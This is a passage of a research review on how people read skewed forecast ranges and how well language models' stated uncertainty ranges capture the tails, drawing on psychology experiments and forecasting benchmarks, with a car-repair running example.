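The risk-perception researchers Johnson and Slovic told members of the American public about a chemical in drinking water. The most likely cancer risk was 1 in a million, with a lower limit of zero and an upper limit of 10 in a million, so the range extended nine times as far above the best estimate as below it. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, about half of the respondents thought the highest number was correct, and the other half disagreed.

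If car owners reacted the same way, half of those who heard the skewed range would plan for 25 days. That would suit an owner who loses nine times as much from planning a day too few as from planning a day too many. The ratio for the hire car is only 4 to 1, so planning for 25 days would raise the average bill from €283 to about €302.

People may react differently when the subject is repairs. The study's message was about cancer and gave no probability for either end of the range. About 40% of respondents also didn't think the government was telling the truth, and people who suspect an agency of playing down a danger have a reason to believe its highest figure.

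Symmetric ranges can cause alarm too. Han and colleagues held focus groups with 48 American adults, most of whom worried more about a colon cancer risk "somewhere between 5% and 13%" than about a risk of 9%. In a later experiment, a range in text raised worry compared with a single figure, while a range on a bar graph lowered it. Some of the alarm therefore seems to come from reading a high number in text, whether or not the range is skewed.

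### Discounting the high end

Benjamin and Budescu (2018), in *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty*, found nearly the opposite reaction to forecasts of sea-level rise. In an online experiment with 937 usable responses, each participant saw two experts' ranges for the rise at ports in southern California over 50 years. The experiment used 30 different pairs of ranges, and each pair together covered 10 to 40 inches. A pair was right-skewed if the narrower range lay towards the low end (for example, 10–15 inches from one expert and 15–40 from the other) and left-skewed if it lay towards the high end. Participants then gave their own best guess and range.

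| Pair of forecasts | Best guess compared with the experts' average | Lower limit given | Upper limit given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-skewed | 1.3 inches below | 12.9 inches | 28.7 inches |
| Symmetric | 1.4 inches below | 14.9 inches | 31.7 inches |
| Left-skewed | 4.8 inches below | 15.5 inches | 30.3 inches |

Participants raised the experts' lower limit by 3 to 6 inches but lowered the upper limit by 8 to 11 inches. They lowered the upper limit most when the forecasts had a long upper tail, which is when an adviser would most want them to notice that tail. When the more precise forecast predicted a large rise, their best guesses moved only part of the way toward it.

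Much of this happened even without skew. When participants saw two identical ranges of 10–40 inches, their upper limits still averaged 31 inches. In an earlier experiment, 130 students who could win money for accurate guesses trimmed both ends about equally, and their best guesses averaged 25.4 inches, almost exactly the midpoint. Benjamin and Budescu add that a few people in the online experiment gave very different answers from the rest, which may have pulled the averages down.

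They suggest that people either distrust worst-case projections, perhaps because they think the forecasters are alarmist, or assume that very high values are less likely than low ones. That assumption would be reasonable for a right-skewed quantity. Participants' politics and beliefs about climate change made no difference, although Dieckmann and colleagues had found that such beliefs affected how people read a single range for global warming.

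These results may differ from Johnson and Slovic's because readers adjust a worst case for what they think the source wants. They might think that an agency wants to calm people about their water and that climate scientists want to alarm people. Neither study tested this explanation. If it is right, people would take an AI system's "25 days" less seriously once they noticed that the system always stresses the downside.

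### A skewed history of spending

An adviser could show people past outcomes instead of ranges. *Understanding and Neutralizing the Expense Prediction Bias* (Howard, Hardisty and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people who have seen a skewed history allow for its tail. The researchers showed 400 people 52 weekly spending totals, one every 1.2 seconds, and asked them to predict the next week's total. One group saw totals spread symmetrically around $200. The other group's totals also had a mean and median of $200, but the most common amount was $190 and there was a long tail of higher amounts. The first group predicted $198 on average and the second $191.

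Howard and colleagues conclude that people predict a typical week, which lies near the mode. The individual answers fit this explanation less well than the average does. In the skewed group, 51% of people answered exactly $200, 31% answered less and 18% answered more. Since the average was $191, those who answered less must have averaged about $172 or lower, well below the mode. The skew led more people to guess low (31%, against 19% in the symmetric group), but most people did not pick the mode.

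The skew in this experiment was slight. Skewness is usually measured as the average cubed distance from the mean, in standard deviations. The spending history had a skewness of 0.29, compared with 2.9 for the repair times in the running example. An owner who predicted the most likely repair time, 6.1 days, would be predicting less than half the mean of 12.8 days.

Real spending is more skewed than spending in the experiment, and people underestimate it by more. Weekly spending by members of Vancity, a Canadian credit union, had a skewness of about 1. In one study, 187 members predicted they would spend $2,277 over four weeks and then spent $2,694.

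### Reasons why this time may differ

Before the fifth week of the Vancity study, half the members wrote down three reasons why their expenses might differ from those of a typical week. Their predictions were 37% higher than the other members' and on average came within $7 of what they spent. The other members' predictions were $80 too low.

Participants were asked only why spending might be *different*, not why it might be higher. In another experiment, with 1,048 Americans, listing reasons why the week might be similar to a typical one did not significantly change predictions, which suggests that people were already thinking of a typical week. In a third experiment, listing three reasons why spending might be different raised predictions from $162 to $238, and listing ten raised them to $277, but the difference between three and ten was not statistically significant.

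The prompt helped most where the distribution had the longest tail. Howard and colleagues tested it on 1,738 users of a British budgeting app, who had to give at least one reason.

| Type of spending | Skewness | Error without the prompt | Error with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 0.98 | 32% too low | 2% too high |
| Groceries | 0.55 | 22% too low | 16% too low |

The prompt had no significant effect on predictions for groceries, so it does not raise every prediction. That helps an adviser who wants to correct for skew without making people too cautious about symmetric outcomes. But skew cannot fully explain the original errors, because people underestimated their grocery bills by a fifth even though those bills were less skewed.

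An AI adviser could adapt the prompt by explaining why a repair might take longer than usual, such as because the garage may have to order a part from abroad or the mechanic may find a second fault after taking the engine apart. Shoppers know about their own trips and birthdays, but most car owners don't know why repairs run late, so the adviser would have to supply the reasons. Howard and colleagues did not test reasons supplied by someone else.

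### Sentences, curves and dots

The format also affects how easily readers can see the longer side. A density plot shows the distribution as a curve, and readers judge probabilities from the area under it. A quantile dotplot shows the distribution as equally likely dots, which readers can count. With 20 dots for the car repair, each would represent a 5% chance. Six dots would fall after day 14, the day of the wedding. Two of those would fall after day 24.5, the later one alone near day 39.

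Kay, Kola and colleagues (2016), in *When(ish) is My Bus?*, developed a dotplot format for phone apps that predict bus arrivals. People's probability estimates varied slightly less with dotplots than with density plots, by a factor of about 1.15.

Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, then tested whether such displays improved decisions. Participants chose when to leave for a bus, saw when it came, and earned more if they spent less time waiting. With 50-dot plots, their choices were more consistent and their expected earnings were 97% of the best possible, five percentage points more than with a single predicted time. Cumulative plots, which show the chance that the bus will have come by each minute, did nearly as well. Both did better than text, which varied in how well it worked depending on the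 probability it stated.

"There is an 80% chance that the bus will arrive in 5 minutes or later" suits someone who can accept a one-in-five chance of missing it, but people with more or less at stake need a different percentile. A text with three quantiles, such as 4, 10 and 25 days for the repair, would help more of these people.

Dots therefore work better than text partly because they give more information, not only because of how they present it. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, re-examined the bus experiment using a method that separates what a display leaves out from what readers get wrong. They illustrate the method with a decision about whether to salt a car park. Someone who fails to salt before a freeze loses 100 points, and someone who salts needlessly loses 10. The forecast low is always 5°C, but its uncertainty varies from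 night to night, so the chance of freezing ranges from under 1% to 16%. Someone who sees only the 5°C does best by never salting, and loses about 8 points a night on average. Someone who also sees the uncertainty, and uses it perfectly, loses 5.7. Readers of a chart that shows the uncertainty could therefore make some mistakes and still lose fewer points than readers who see only the number.

The best display for reading a probability may not be the best one for acting on it. In a fantasy sports game designed by Kale and colleagues, players estimated probabilities best with quantile dotplots but made their best decisions with density plots and intervals. *Decoupling Judgment and Decision Making* (Oral, Dragicevic and colleagues, 2023) compared the two tasks in two experiments with 601 people in all. Everyone saw the same options, with their costs, rewards and chances of success. Some people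 said which option was best, while others chose one.

The first experiment found no clear difference, possibly because the problems were too easy. In the second, which used harder problems, people who made a choice did somewhat better than people who gave a judgement, and were less likely to favour doing nothing. Oral and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. It is a reason to be cautious about the earlier results on sea levels and spending, because they mostly show what people believed rather than what they would have done. For example, someone who says the sea will rise by 20 inches might still vote for a wall that could withstand 40.

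### Forecasts read aloud

Voice assistants can't show dots. *From Delays to Densities* (Stokes, Sanker and colleagues, 2024) compared speech, text and charts in an experiment with 109 people who managed an imaginary road maintenance company. On each of 12 nights, they decided whether to salt the roads for $1,000 or risk a $3,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. The best policy was to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 33%.

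The text gave the most likely low, the range with a 50% chance of containing the actual low, the extremes, and whether a warmer or cooler night was more likely. The spoken version used the same words in a synthetic voice. Some participants received text or speech with added hedges such as "might" and "could potentially", and the hedged speech was also slower and had pauses.

Stokes and colleagues report the forecast temperatures at which people were equally likely to salt or not. The table converts these temperatures into chances of freezing, assuming a standard deviation of 1°F, about the same as the forecasts'.

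| Format | Chance of freezing at which people began to salt |
|---|---|
| Speech | 53% (49% with hedges) |
| Text | 39% (35% with hedges) |
| Charts | 32% with a dotplot, 28% with a density plot |
| Best policy | 33% |

People who heard the forecast took more risk than people who saw a chart. The difference between speech and text was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance. Listeners also rated the forecast as more trustworthy than people who saw text or a chart did. Hedging made no significant difference to decisions or trust, so a hesitant tone is a poor substitute for stating the risk clearly.

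Memory may explain part of the problem, since listeners could replay the forecast but played it only once in 72% of trials. A skewed range would probably be harder to remember than these forecasts, which had little skew because their temperatures came from a normal distribution. A voice assistant that knows about the wedding might therefore do better to start with the chance that matters: "There's about a one in three chance that the car won't be ready by day 14."

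### Whether the worst case crowds out its probability

A common objection to naming the worst case is that people who picture a disaster may stop asking how likely it is. Psychologists call this probability neglect. An owner prone to it would take the same precautions against a five-week repair whether its chance was 2% or 20%.

The road-salting experiments count against a strong version of this claim. In the study by Stokes and colleagues, the penalty for ice was the same every night, and people's decisions still followed its probability. In a similar task, Joslyn and LeClerc found that people whose forecasts included uncertainty were more likely to salt when they should, and to save their money when they shouldn't, than people given a single figure. If people had focused on the danger and ignored its probability, they would have salted more on safe nights too.

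These were decisions about money, and more upsetting outcomes may have a different effect. Oral and colleagues describe an experiment by Castro and colleagues in which people decided whether to send blankets to alpacas that might die of cold. Some people sent blankets every time, whatever the forecast.

Oral and colleagues expected something similar in their own experiments, which included a scenario about sending supplies to war orphans. Instead, people in the second experiment who had to choose an aid organisation did better than those who only judged which was best. Some participants said they had tried to balance the help for the children against the chance of the goods arriving. Concern for the victims may have led them to pay more attention to the probabilities, though the options described a chance of success, not disaster.

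Pictures can also make a risk seem more pressing. Some studies have found that people pay more for a product that reduces a health risk when they see the risk as a grid of icons rather than as numbers, perhaps because the icons draw attention to the people who are harmed. A dotplot might similarly draw attention to the slowest repairs.

So people do not generally ignore probabilities when they hear about a bad outcome, but some may ignore them when the outcome is distressing. A worried patient may be more likely to do this than a car owner. None of these results isolates the effect of presenting the worst case first. That would take an experiment that kept the stated probabilities the same and changed only whether the worst case came first.

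Leaving out the number can make a bad outcome sound rarer than it is. Teigen and colleagues showed people data on laptop batteries that had lasted between 2.5 and 4.5 hours. When asked for an "improbable" battery life, people preferred 5 or 6 hours, which had never occurred, to durations that had occurred 10% of the time. An owner told that a 25-day repair is "unlikely" may therefore think it almost never happens, although one repair in ten takes about that long or longer.

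### Warnings without numbers

Many AI products give an even vaguer warning, such as "AI can make mistakes". Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether a fuller warning would help people who ask chatbots about their health. Of the 500 participants, 116 saw only the short warning. The rest read cards about the risks of language models, each with an explanation and an example of a bad answer. Everyone then read the same five chatbot conversations on subjects such as diabetes, arthritis and loneliness.

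| Measure, on a five-point scale | Short disclaimer | Risk cards |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI for health information | 3.13 | 2.73 |
| Confidence in deciding when to use it | 3.97 | 3.85 |

The cards lowered trust, especially when they described risks specific to health. People's confidence about when to rely on a chatbot fell slightly, but the change was not statistically significant. Explaining how language models produce errors had no clear effect on either measure.

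The cards did lead people to distinguish between some uses. They made people less inclined to choose chatbots over web search for medical questions and for help with living with an impairment, but people still preferred chatbots for companionship. In an exploratory analysis, people who knew more about AI were more confident about when to use it if they had read the cards, while those who knew less mainly became less trusting. Zhou and colleagues did not measure whether people's decisions improved, and lower trust could lead people to reject good answers as well as bad ones.

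Giving the probability of a bad outcome gives people something more specific to act on than a general warning. "One repair in ten takes more than 25 days" helps an owner decide how long to book a hire car, while "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to a two-day repair and a five-week one. Joslyn and LeClerc found that including the uncertainty in a weather forecast improved decisions and trust. But Zhou and colleagues' cards described the chatbot's own failings and gave no probabilities for health outcomes, so their experiment does not show how people would respond to a numerical worst case from an AI system.

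None of the experiments in this section compared symmetric and skewed ranges from an AI adviser forecasting a skewed outcome. Such an experiment could give some owners "10 days, give or take 5" and others "about 10 days, but anywhere from 4 to 25", then record how many days of car hire each group booked.

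## How well language models' ranges capture the tails

An asymmetric range helps a car owner only if both ends are roughly right. In the experiments on readers, the researchers wrote the forecasts themselves, but an AI system has to estimate both ends from its training data or from what it can look up. Several studies have compared the resulting ranges with actual outcomes.

### Ranges that miss too often

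*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,000 numerical questions. The questions came from news articles and concerned quantities that became known between September 2025 and January 2026, such as the year's shortfall in the supply of silver. In the main test, each model could search about 320,000 articles from January to August 2025 before giving a median and a 90% range.

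No model's ranges contained 90% of the outcomes. The table shows four of the results and what each would mean for the car repair, with a perfectly calibrated model for comparison. The car repair figures depend on the assumptions that the system has the right median and the right kind of skew, and that outcomes fall above its range as often as below it.

| Model | Coverage of its 90% ranges | Repair range with the same coverage | Repairs that overrun it |
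|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly calibrated | 90% | 3.2 to 31.6 days | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% | 4.2 to 24.1 days | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% | 4.4 to 22.5 days | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% | 5.0 to 20.1 days | 16% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% | 5.4 to 18.4 days | 19% |

With 1,000 questions, chance could move each coverage figure by two or three points, so the order of the leading models is uncertain. The shortfall in coverage is too large to be due to chance. Even the best model's ranges were too narrow, as if the repair's 80% range had been labelled a 90% range. Newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally had better coverage than their predecessors.

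Ordinary users may get narrower ranges than these, because few ask for a particular confidence level. When Qin and Andriushchenko removed the 90% confidence level from the prompt, coverage fell to 68% for GPT-5.4 and from 74% to 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. The problem was also worse further out in the tails. In a separate test of three models at 80%, 90% and 95% confidence, the ranges widened as the requested level rose, but coverage fell further short of that level.

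Coverage also fell as the quantities got larger. Most models covered more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of answers above 100,000, and several covered less than half of those. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that models have trouble with scale. But large numbers tend to come from different subjects, such as company revenues rather than counts of events, so harder questions may explain some of the decline.

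The models gave wider ranges, relative to the size of the answer, on questions where their central estimates were further off. Longer reasoning improved coverage for some models. Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65% to 73% between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, while GPT-5.1's did not improve overall.

### Beliefs with the tails cut off

One possible explanation for narrow ranges is that a model uses only part of what it has learned each time it answers. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) developed this idea in *LLMs are Overconfident* to explain results on FermiEval, a set of estimation puzzles from school science competitions. A typical question is how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. Each correct answer is a power of ten (10¹³ for the pennies), and the model gives a range between two powers of ten.

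On average, ranges that should have contained 99% of the answers contained about 65%. Asking for a higher confidence level hardly changed the share they contained. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained 63% of the answers when it was prompted for 90% ranges, 59% for 95% ranges and 64% for 99% ranges.

Epstein and colleagues call their explanation a "perception tunnel". Suppose the model's training supports some full distribution of possible answers. In each reply, the model uses only a slice that holds a share *β* of the probability, and treats the slice as the whole. The slice starts at a random point, so it may leave out the low answers, the high answers or some of both. If the model then reports a range that covers 1 − *α* of the slice, the range holds this much of the full distribution:

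probability inside the stated range = (1 − *α*) · *β*

As the requested confidence approaches 100%, coverage rises only to *β*. If *β* were 0.65 and the full distribution were accurate, coverage would be 58.5% for a 90% range and 64% for a 99% range. These figures are close to what GPT-4o-mini achieved.

If the theory is right, a reader can infer little about skew from a single answer. In the car repair example, a system whose slice left out the slowest 35% of repairs would give a 90% range of 2.7 to 12.3 days, while one whose slice left out the quickest 35% would give 8.1 to 36.4 days. Both ranges would come from the same underlying beliefs, and the owner couldn't tell which kind of slice had produced the answer.

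The theory would explain the flat coverage, but coverage would also be flat if the models simply gave ranges of similar width whatever confidence level the prompt asked for. FermiEval also used small, cheap models that are now old, including Claude 3.5 Haiku. The newer models in QuantSightBench widened their ranges when asked for more confidence, so their coverage was not flat.

### Knowledge worth five invoices

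In *OPENESTIMATE*, Renda, Ross and Andreas asked six models to state a full distribution for each of 178 statistics calculated from databases on American health, jobs and company finance. Most of the statistics combined randomly chosen conditions, such as the average weight of adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood, so the answers were unlikely to appear in any training text. The researchers measured how much information each distribution contained by comparing it with a small sample of real data.

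The distributions were about as accurate as estimates from five database records. OpenAI's o4-mini was more accurate than a five-record estimate on 74% of the health statistics, 51% of the finance statistics and 37% of the salary statistics. When compared with 30-record estimates, it was more accurate on 38% of the health statistics and 9% of the salary statistics, but still on 51% of the finance statistics. Skew in the data probably explains the finance result, since a few very large deals can distort the average of even 30 companies.

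Five records can give a fair idea of the middle of a distribution but little information about its tail. In the running example, one repair in ten takes longer than 24.5 days, yet a car owner who looked at five of the garage's invoices would have a 59% chance of seeing no repair that long. A model with only as much information as five invoices contain would need to estimate the length of the tail from general knowledge, such as the fact that repair times tend to be lognormal.

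The models appear to have some ability to identify skewed quantities. They chose normal distributions for quantities such as wages and lognormal ones for quantities such as the value of start-ups. However, the prompt made this easy by offering three distributions and describing the lognormal as suited to positive, often right-skewed quantities. The distributions also described uncertainty about an *average*, so even an accurate one for the average length of a repair would not show an owner how long a single repair might take.

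### When fast growth breaks

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found a class of forecasts for which better models give worse ranges, contrary to what the other studies so far suggest. They tested 29 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model gave its 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles for each quantity, and they scored the resulting distribution with the CRPS, which penalises distance from the outcome.

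They then compared each model's forecasting score with its place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many standard AI tests. A rank correlation of +1 would mean that more capable models always forecast better, and −1 would mean that they always forecast worse.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) took its first data from Freeciv, a computer game in which players build empires. AI players start a game, the researchers pause it, and a forecasting model reads a report on the state of each civilisation. The model then predicts quantities such as a civilisation's treasury, population or number of cities. Because the answers come from resuming the game, they are available at once and can't have appeared in any training data.

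More capable models did better on the nearest of seven forecast dates (correlation +0.67) but worse on the furthest (−0.42). The reversal occurred for all four quantities that often fall during a game, although only the treasury result was statistically significant on its own. It did not occur for the number of technologies, which can never fall, or for the overall score.

A game has too many moving parts to show the cause, so Merrill and colleagues generated 50 artificial epidemics. Their model divides a population of *N* people into *S* who can still catch the disease, *I* who are infected and *R* who have recovered:

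new infections per day = *b* · *S* · *I* / *N*

Here *b* is the rate of transmission. While nearly everyone can still catch the disease, each day's new infections are proportional to the number already infected, so cases grow exponentially. Between days 70 and 149, a public health measure cuts *b* by 30% to 70%. The forecasting models received only the first 60 days, as an unlabeled list of numbers, and forecast up to 210 days ahead.

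The correlation was −0.62. In a control test, where the series rose in a straight line before a similar drop, it was +0.61, so a sudden drop alone did not put the better models at a disadvantage. The correlation stayed positive when the drop was permanent.

Forecasts can go much further wrong when growth is exponential than when it is linear. A series that doubles every week would grow about a billionfold in 210 days, so a model that extends the trend even part of the way will produce enormous figures. A straight line that started from zero would end up only four or five times as high. Merrill and colleagues' experiment shows how much extending the trend hurts a forecast when the trend breaks. They did not test fast growth that continues without a break, where extending the trend might have made forecasts more accurate.

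The table gives their results for real data as well. In each case the models saw unlabelled numbers.

| Data | Correlation between capability and accuracy |
|---|---|
| New COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US cities, three years after December 2005 | −0.67 |
| Consumer prices in 12 episodes of hyperinflation | −0.59 |
| Measles in US states, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
| Measles in US states, 16 weeks ahead | −0.42 |
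| Recent influenza seasons in US regions | +0.14 (not statistically significant) |

The measles result is the best evidence that the problem would affect ordinary forecasts. The researchers chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because they knew the trends had broken. For measles, they used all 1,339 series with adequate records from 1928 to 1962, before the vaccine, whether the season was mild or severe. The estimate is imprecise, though, with a 95% interval from −0.70 to −0.03. Influenza grows less explosively, which may be why it showed no reversal.

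More capable models also differ in other ways, such as their developer and training methods. A smaller experiment with Meta's Llama 3.1 separated the effect of size from that of the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. It tested models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), each before and after assistant training. On artificial epidemics 210 days ahead, the smaller model's median error was about 190 cases before assistant training and 230 after it. The larger model's was 680 before and 23,000 after. On straight-line data, size and assistant training made almost no difference. These models continued the list of numbers instead of stating percentiles, so the effect of assistant training on stated ranges remains uncertain.

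The newest models may behave differently from those in the study. The most capable model studied, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 155 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, compared with 161.7 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 162.5 for Claude Fable 5, from June 2026.

### A 90th percentile that is both too low and too high

The loss of accuracy came mainly from the upper end of the range. In the Freeciv forecasts, the correlation between capability and the accuracy of the 90th percentile fell from +0.78 at the nearest date to −0.57 at the furthest. The correlation for the 10th percentile hardly changed. More capable models raised their upper percentiles to follow the growth but left the bottom of the range about where weaker models put it. This made their ranges wider, with a long upper side, when the main risk to the forecast was that growth would stop.

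The models' stated 90th percentiles were usually too low. The stated value should be above the outcome 90% of the time, but averaged across models, it was above the outcome 61% of the time in Freeciv and only 21% of the time for measles 16 weeks ahead. More capable models came closer to 90%, but their scores were worse.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose six measles seasons end with 100 cases a week and four end with 400. One model gives a 90th percentile of 200 for every season. Only six of the ten outcomes fall below it, when about nine should, and the average pinball loss is 78. Another model gives 450 for nine of the seasons but extends the trend to 50,000 for one of the mild ones. All ten outcomes fall below its forecasts, which is closer to nine, but its average loss is 519, almost all of it from the one extreme forecast.

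Merrill and colleagues explain their results by saying that higher upper ends help in severe cases and are penalized more in mild cases, which are more common. Their measles counts don't fit the second half of that explanation well, because most outcomes were above the stated 90th percentile. A minority of huge overestimates seems to explain the measles results better. Several models, including o4-mini, had an average CRPS of more than 100,000 cases, while three versions of Mistral Large, an older and less capable model, averaged around 400.

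How bad this looks depends on the scale of the score. Qin and Andriushchenko scored the models' ranges on a logarithmic scale, where an upper end that is ten times too high adds only 2.3 points to the width. This keeps questions with answers in the billions from dominating those with single-digit answers, but it also makes huge overestimates look mild. The unlogged score would better suit a hospital that pays for every bed it prepares, because it reflects the number of extra beds.

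### What models know about the thing they forecast

Someone who asks about house prices in Phoenix will usually name the city, so tests with unlabelled numbers may make models look worse than they would in practice. Merrill and colleagues therefore repeated the forecasts and told the models what the numbers measured. For COVID-19, naming the country and start date raised the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. For house prices, the correlation rose by 0.86, to just above zero. It improved by 0.36 for measles and 0.24 for the artificial epidemics.

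For hyperinflation it did not change, even though the models had the relevant knowledge. When asked what was happening in each country at the time, four of them correctly identified the inflation crisis in 46 of 48 answers.

Claude Opus 4.6 even mentioned the right possibility while forecasting Brazilian prices from 1985 to 1989, writing that "hyperinflation could also stabilize (currency reform), adding downside uncertainty". But it still followed the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times higher than the eventual outcome. An adviser can therefore mention a risk in its explanation and leave it out of its numbers, and a user who read only the explanation would think the forecast had allowed for it.

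A general warning did not work as well as naming the subject. Adding the sentence "the current trend may or may not continue" reduced the problem for house prices, but the correlation was still −0.60 for COVID-19 and −0.50 for hyperinflation. More reasoning did not reliably help either. Turning on extended reasoning for three leading models barely changed their measles scores at 16 and 20 weeks.

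### Why yes-or-no questions miss it

In most tests of AI forecasting, systems estimate the probability of an event, and the leading systems do this very well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The study by Merrill and colleagues, who work at the same institute, suggests that such results reveal little about how well the systems' ranges capture the tails.

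In Freeciv, more capable models did worse at forecasting quantities but better on yes-or-no questions about the same worlds, where the correlation between capability and performance was +0.45. To rule out the wording of the questions as the cause, the researchers used the five percentiles each model had already given to calculate the implied probability that the outcome would exceed a threshold. The correlation was +0.50 when they scored these probabilities and −0.51 when they scored the same forecasts with the CRPS.

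A yes-or-no score limits the penalty for an absurdly high estimate. Suppose two models agree that a measles season has a 75% chance of ending below 300 cases a week, but one puts its 90th percentile at 450 and the other at 50,000. The season ends at 100 cases a week. Both models get the same score on whether cases will exceed 200. A question about exceeding 10,000 cases would separate them, but the second model would lose only about 0.05 points out of a possible 1.

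The CRPS adds up these penalties over every threshold. Between the 75th and 90th percentiles, the penalties total about 5 points for the first model and about 1,600 for the second. No single threshold could replace this sum. On the measles data, Merrill and colleagues tested nine thresholds, from low to high, and more capable models did better at all of them.

The Forecasting Research Institute planned to add quantile questions to ForecastBench in autumn 2026. The results could show whether the systems that match superforecasters on probabilities can also accurately estimate the ends of a range.

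### Misses above and misses below

QuantSightBench and FermiEval report only total coverage, which doesn't show whether a range is too short on one side. OpenEstimate comes closer to measuring each tail separately, because Renda and colleagues counted how many true values fell into each quarter of the stated distributions. For all the models, more than 25% of the true values fell into the lowest quarter, so the estimates tended to be too high. For company finance, the highest quarter also held more than 25%, so the distributions were too narrow on both sides.

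The measles forecasts erred in the other direction, with most outcomes above the stated 90th percentile. So an adviser can't fix its ranges by always lengthening the upper side. That would have helped with measles, but it would have made the OpenEstimate results worse wherever too many true values fell in the lowest quarter of the model's distribution and not in the highest. The ranges also aren't always too narrow, since the models were underconfident about salaries.

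Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld tested the stated skew in the Bank of England's forecasts, but none of these studies did the same for language models. The studies could have checked whether outcomes tended to fall further from the median on the longer side of the model's range. QuantSightBench's prompt asks for a lower end, a median and an upper end, so its records should allow this test. Its 1,000 questions would provide far more data than the Bank's fan charts did.

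Models sometimes make one side of a range longer without being asked. When asked for the population of greater Montreal in 2027, GPT-5.1 gave 4.76 million, with a range from 4.52 to 4.96 million. The lower side is slightly longer, which the model linked to official projections of a decline. A test of skew would show whether such choices are right more often than wrong.

### What each failure does to the advice

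Ranges that are too narrow cause problems for all three views of what an adviser should say. If a system reports the true shape of the uncertainty, outcomes fall outside its range too often. If it leads with the downside, it makes the bad case sound rarer than it is. A symmetric range such as "10 days, give or take 5" also misses too many outcomes, but it is the easiest to correct because it has only one width to adjust.

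A range that is too narrow can do little harm when the owner needs a figure not far from the middle. If a system's range for the repair were as narrow as GPT-5.4's ranges were, it would put the 80th percentile at about 15 days instead of 18. The owner with the hire car would then pay an average of €289, only €6 more than the lowest possible average. The error would be larger for an owner who needs the repair time that only one job in twenty exceeds, because the system would give 22.5 days instead of 31.6.

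The cost of setting the upper end far too high has no such limit. If the system put the 80th percentile at 180 days, ten times too high, an owner who followed the advice would spend €1,800 on car hire. Most people would reject an estimate of 180 days for a car repair, but an absurd forecast of cases in a growing epidemic is harder to recognise.

This failure does most harm to downside-first advice about quantities where high is bad, such as infections or inflation, because the adviser would open with the high end of its range, which is its least reliable number. For house prices, the bad outcomes are low, so the adviser would open with the 10th percentile. In the tests on games and measles, more capable models were about as accurate at the 10th percentile as less capable ones.

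This is also a problem for reporting the true shape, because a very long upper side looks like real skew. Supporters of symmetric ranges can fairly point out that their format would rule out a range such as 80 to 50,000 around a median of 200. But it would not have corrected the Brazilian forecast, whose median was millions of times too high.

Repair times, like most everyday durations, don't grow exponentially and then collapse, so the main danger for the car owner is that the latest date in the range is too early. The case for skewed ranges is weaker for a quantity that has been climbing steeply, unless the system has a good record of forecasting that specific kind of quantity.

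## Getting a skewed range out of a model and into words

Before the car's owner reads a forecast, a system has to get numbers out of a language model, correct them if it has a record of past errors, and put them into a sentence. It can lose the skew at any of these steps. The owner might then read "10 days, give or take 8" even though the available information would support "about 10 days, but anywhere from 4 to 25".

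### Reading the distribution inside the model

A language model writes a number piece by piece and gives every possible next piece a probability. These probabilities imply a distribution over complete numbers before the model has written anything. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, tried to read that distribution from the model's activations, the values it computes internally while processing the text.

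Researchers gave Llama-2-7B, an older model from Meta, sequences of numbers to continue and drew 100 continuations of each. They then trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict seven percentiles of those continuations from Llama's activations alone. The probe minimises the pinball loss and estimates each percentile separately, so the two sides of its range can differ in width.

The probe's 90% ranges contained about 91% of the model's own answers. That share fell to 82% on kinds of real data that were new to the probe, and to 68% when the probe had trained only on artificial data. These figures compare the ranges with the model's answers, not with actual outcomes. If a model's answers about a car repair all lay between 8 and 12 days, a perfect probe would report 8 to 12 days, however long repairs actually take.

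Piskorz and colleagues checked the width and coverage of the ranges, but not whether the ranges were longer on the correct side. Their method also requires access to the model's activations, which developers of closed models rarely give, and a separate probe for each model.

### Sampling many answers

Anyone can ask a model the same question many times and take percentiles of the answers, but the percentiles in the tails are the least reliable. With 25 answers, the 90th percentile depends on the highest two or three.

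Language models are also poor at producing random numbers from a given distribution. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models to sample from 15 named distributions. When a model wrote 1,000 numbers in one response, the median model passed a statistical test on only 7% of the distributions, and the best passed on 40%. When the researchers made 1,000 separate requests for one number each, 10 of the 11 models failed on every distribution.

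If a sample of this size fails the test for a continuous distribution, the share of its numbers below some value is off by at least 7 percentage points. If that happened at the top of the repair's range, the apparent 90th percentile could really be the 83rd, which is 19.5 days instead of 24.5. Accuracy was worse for more complex distributions, and the hardest group included most of the skewed curves that suit waiting times, such as the gamma.

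A model's failure to imitate a stated distribution is a reason not to treat 25 sampled answers about repairs as 25 draws from the real garage, though it doesn't prove that the answers have the wrong spread. Zhao and colleagues note that developers usually avoid the problem by having the model write code that calls a random number generator. A system that has settled on a median of 10 days and a log standard deviation of 0.7 can calculate the percentiles from the formula without sampling.

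### Asking for the range directly

The easiest method is to ask for a low, a middle and a high figure. These can show skew, which a request for "an estimate and a margin of error" rules out.

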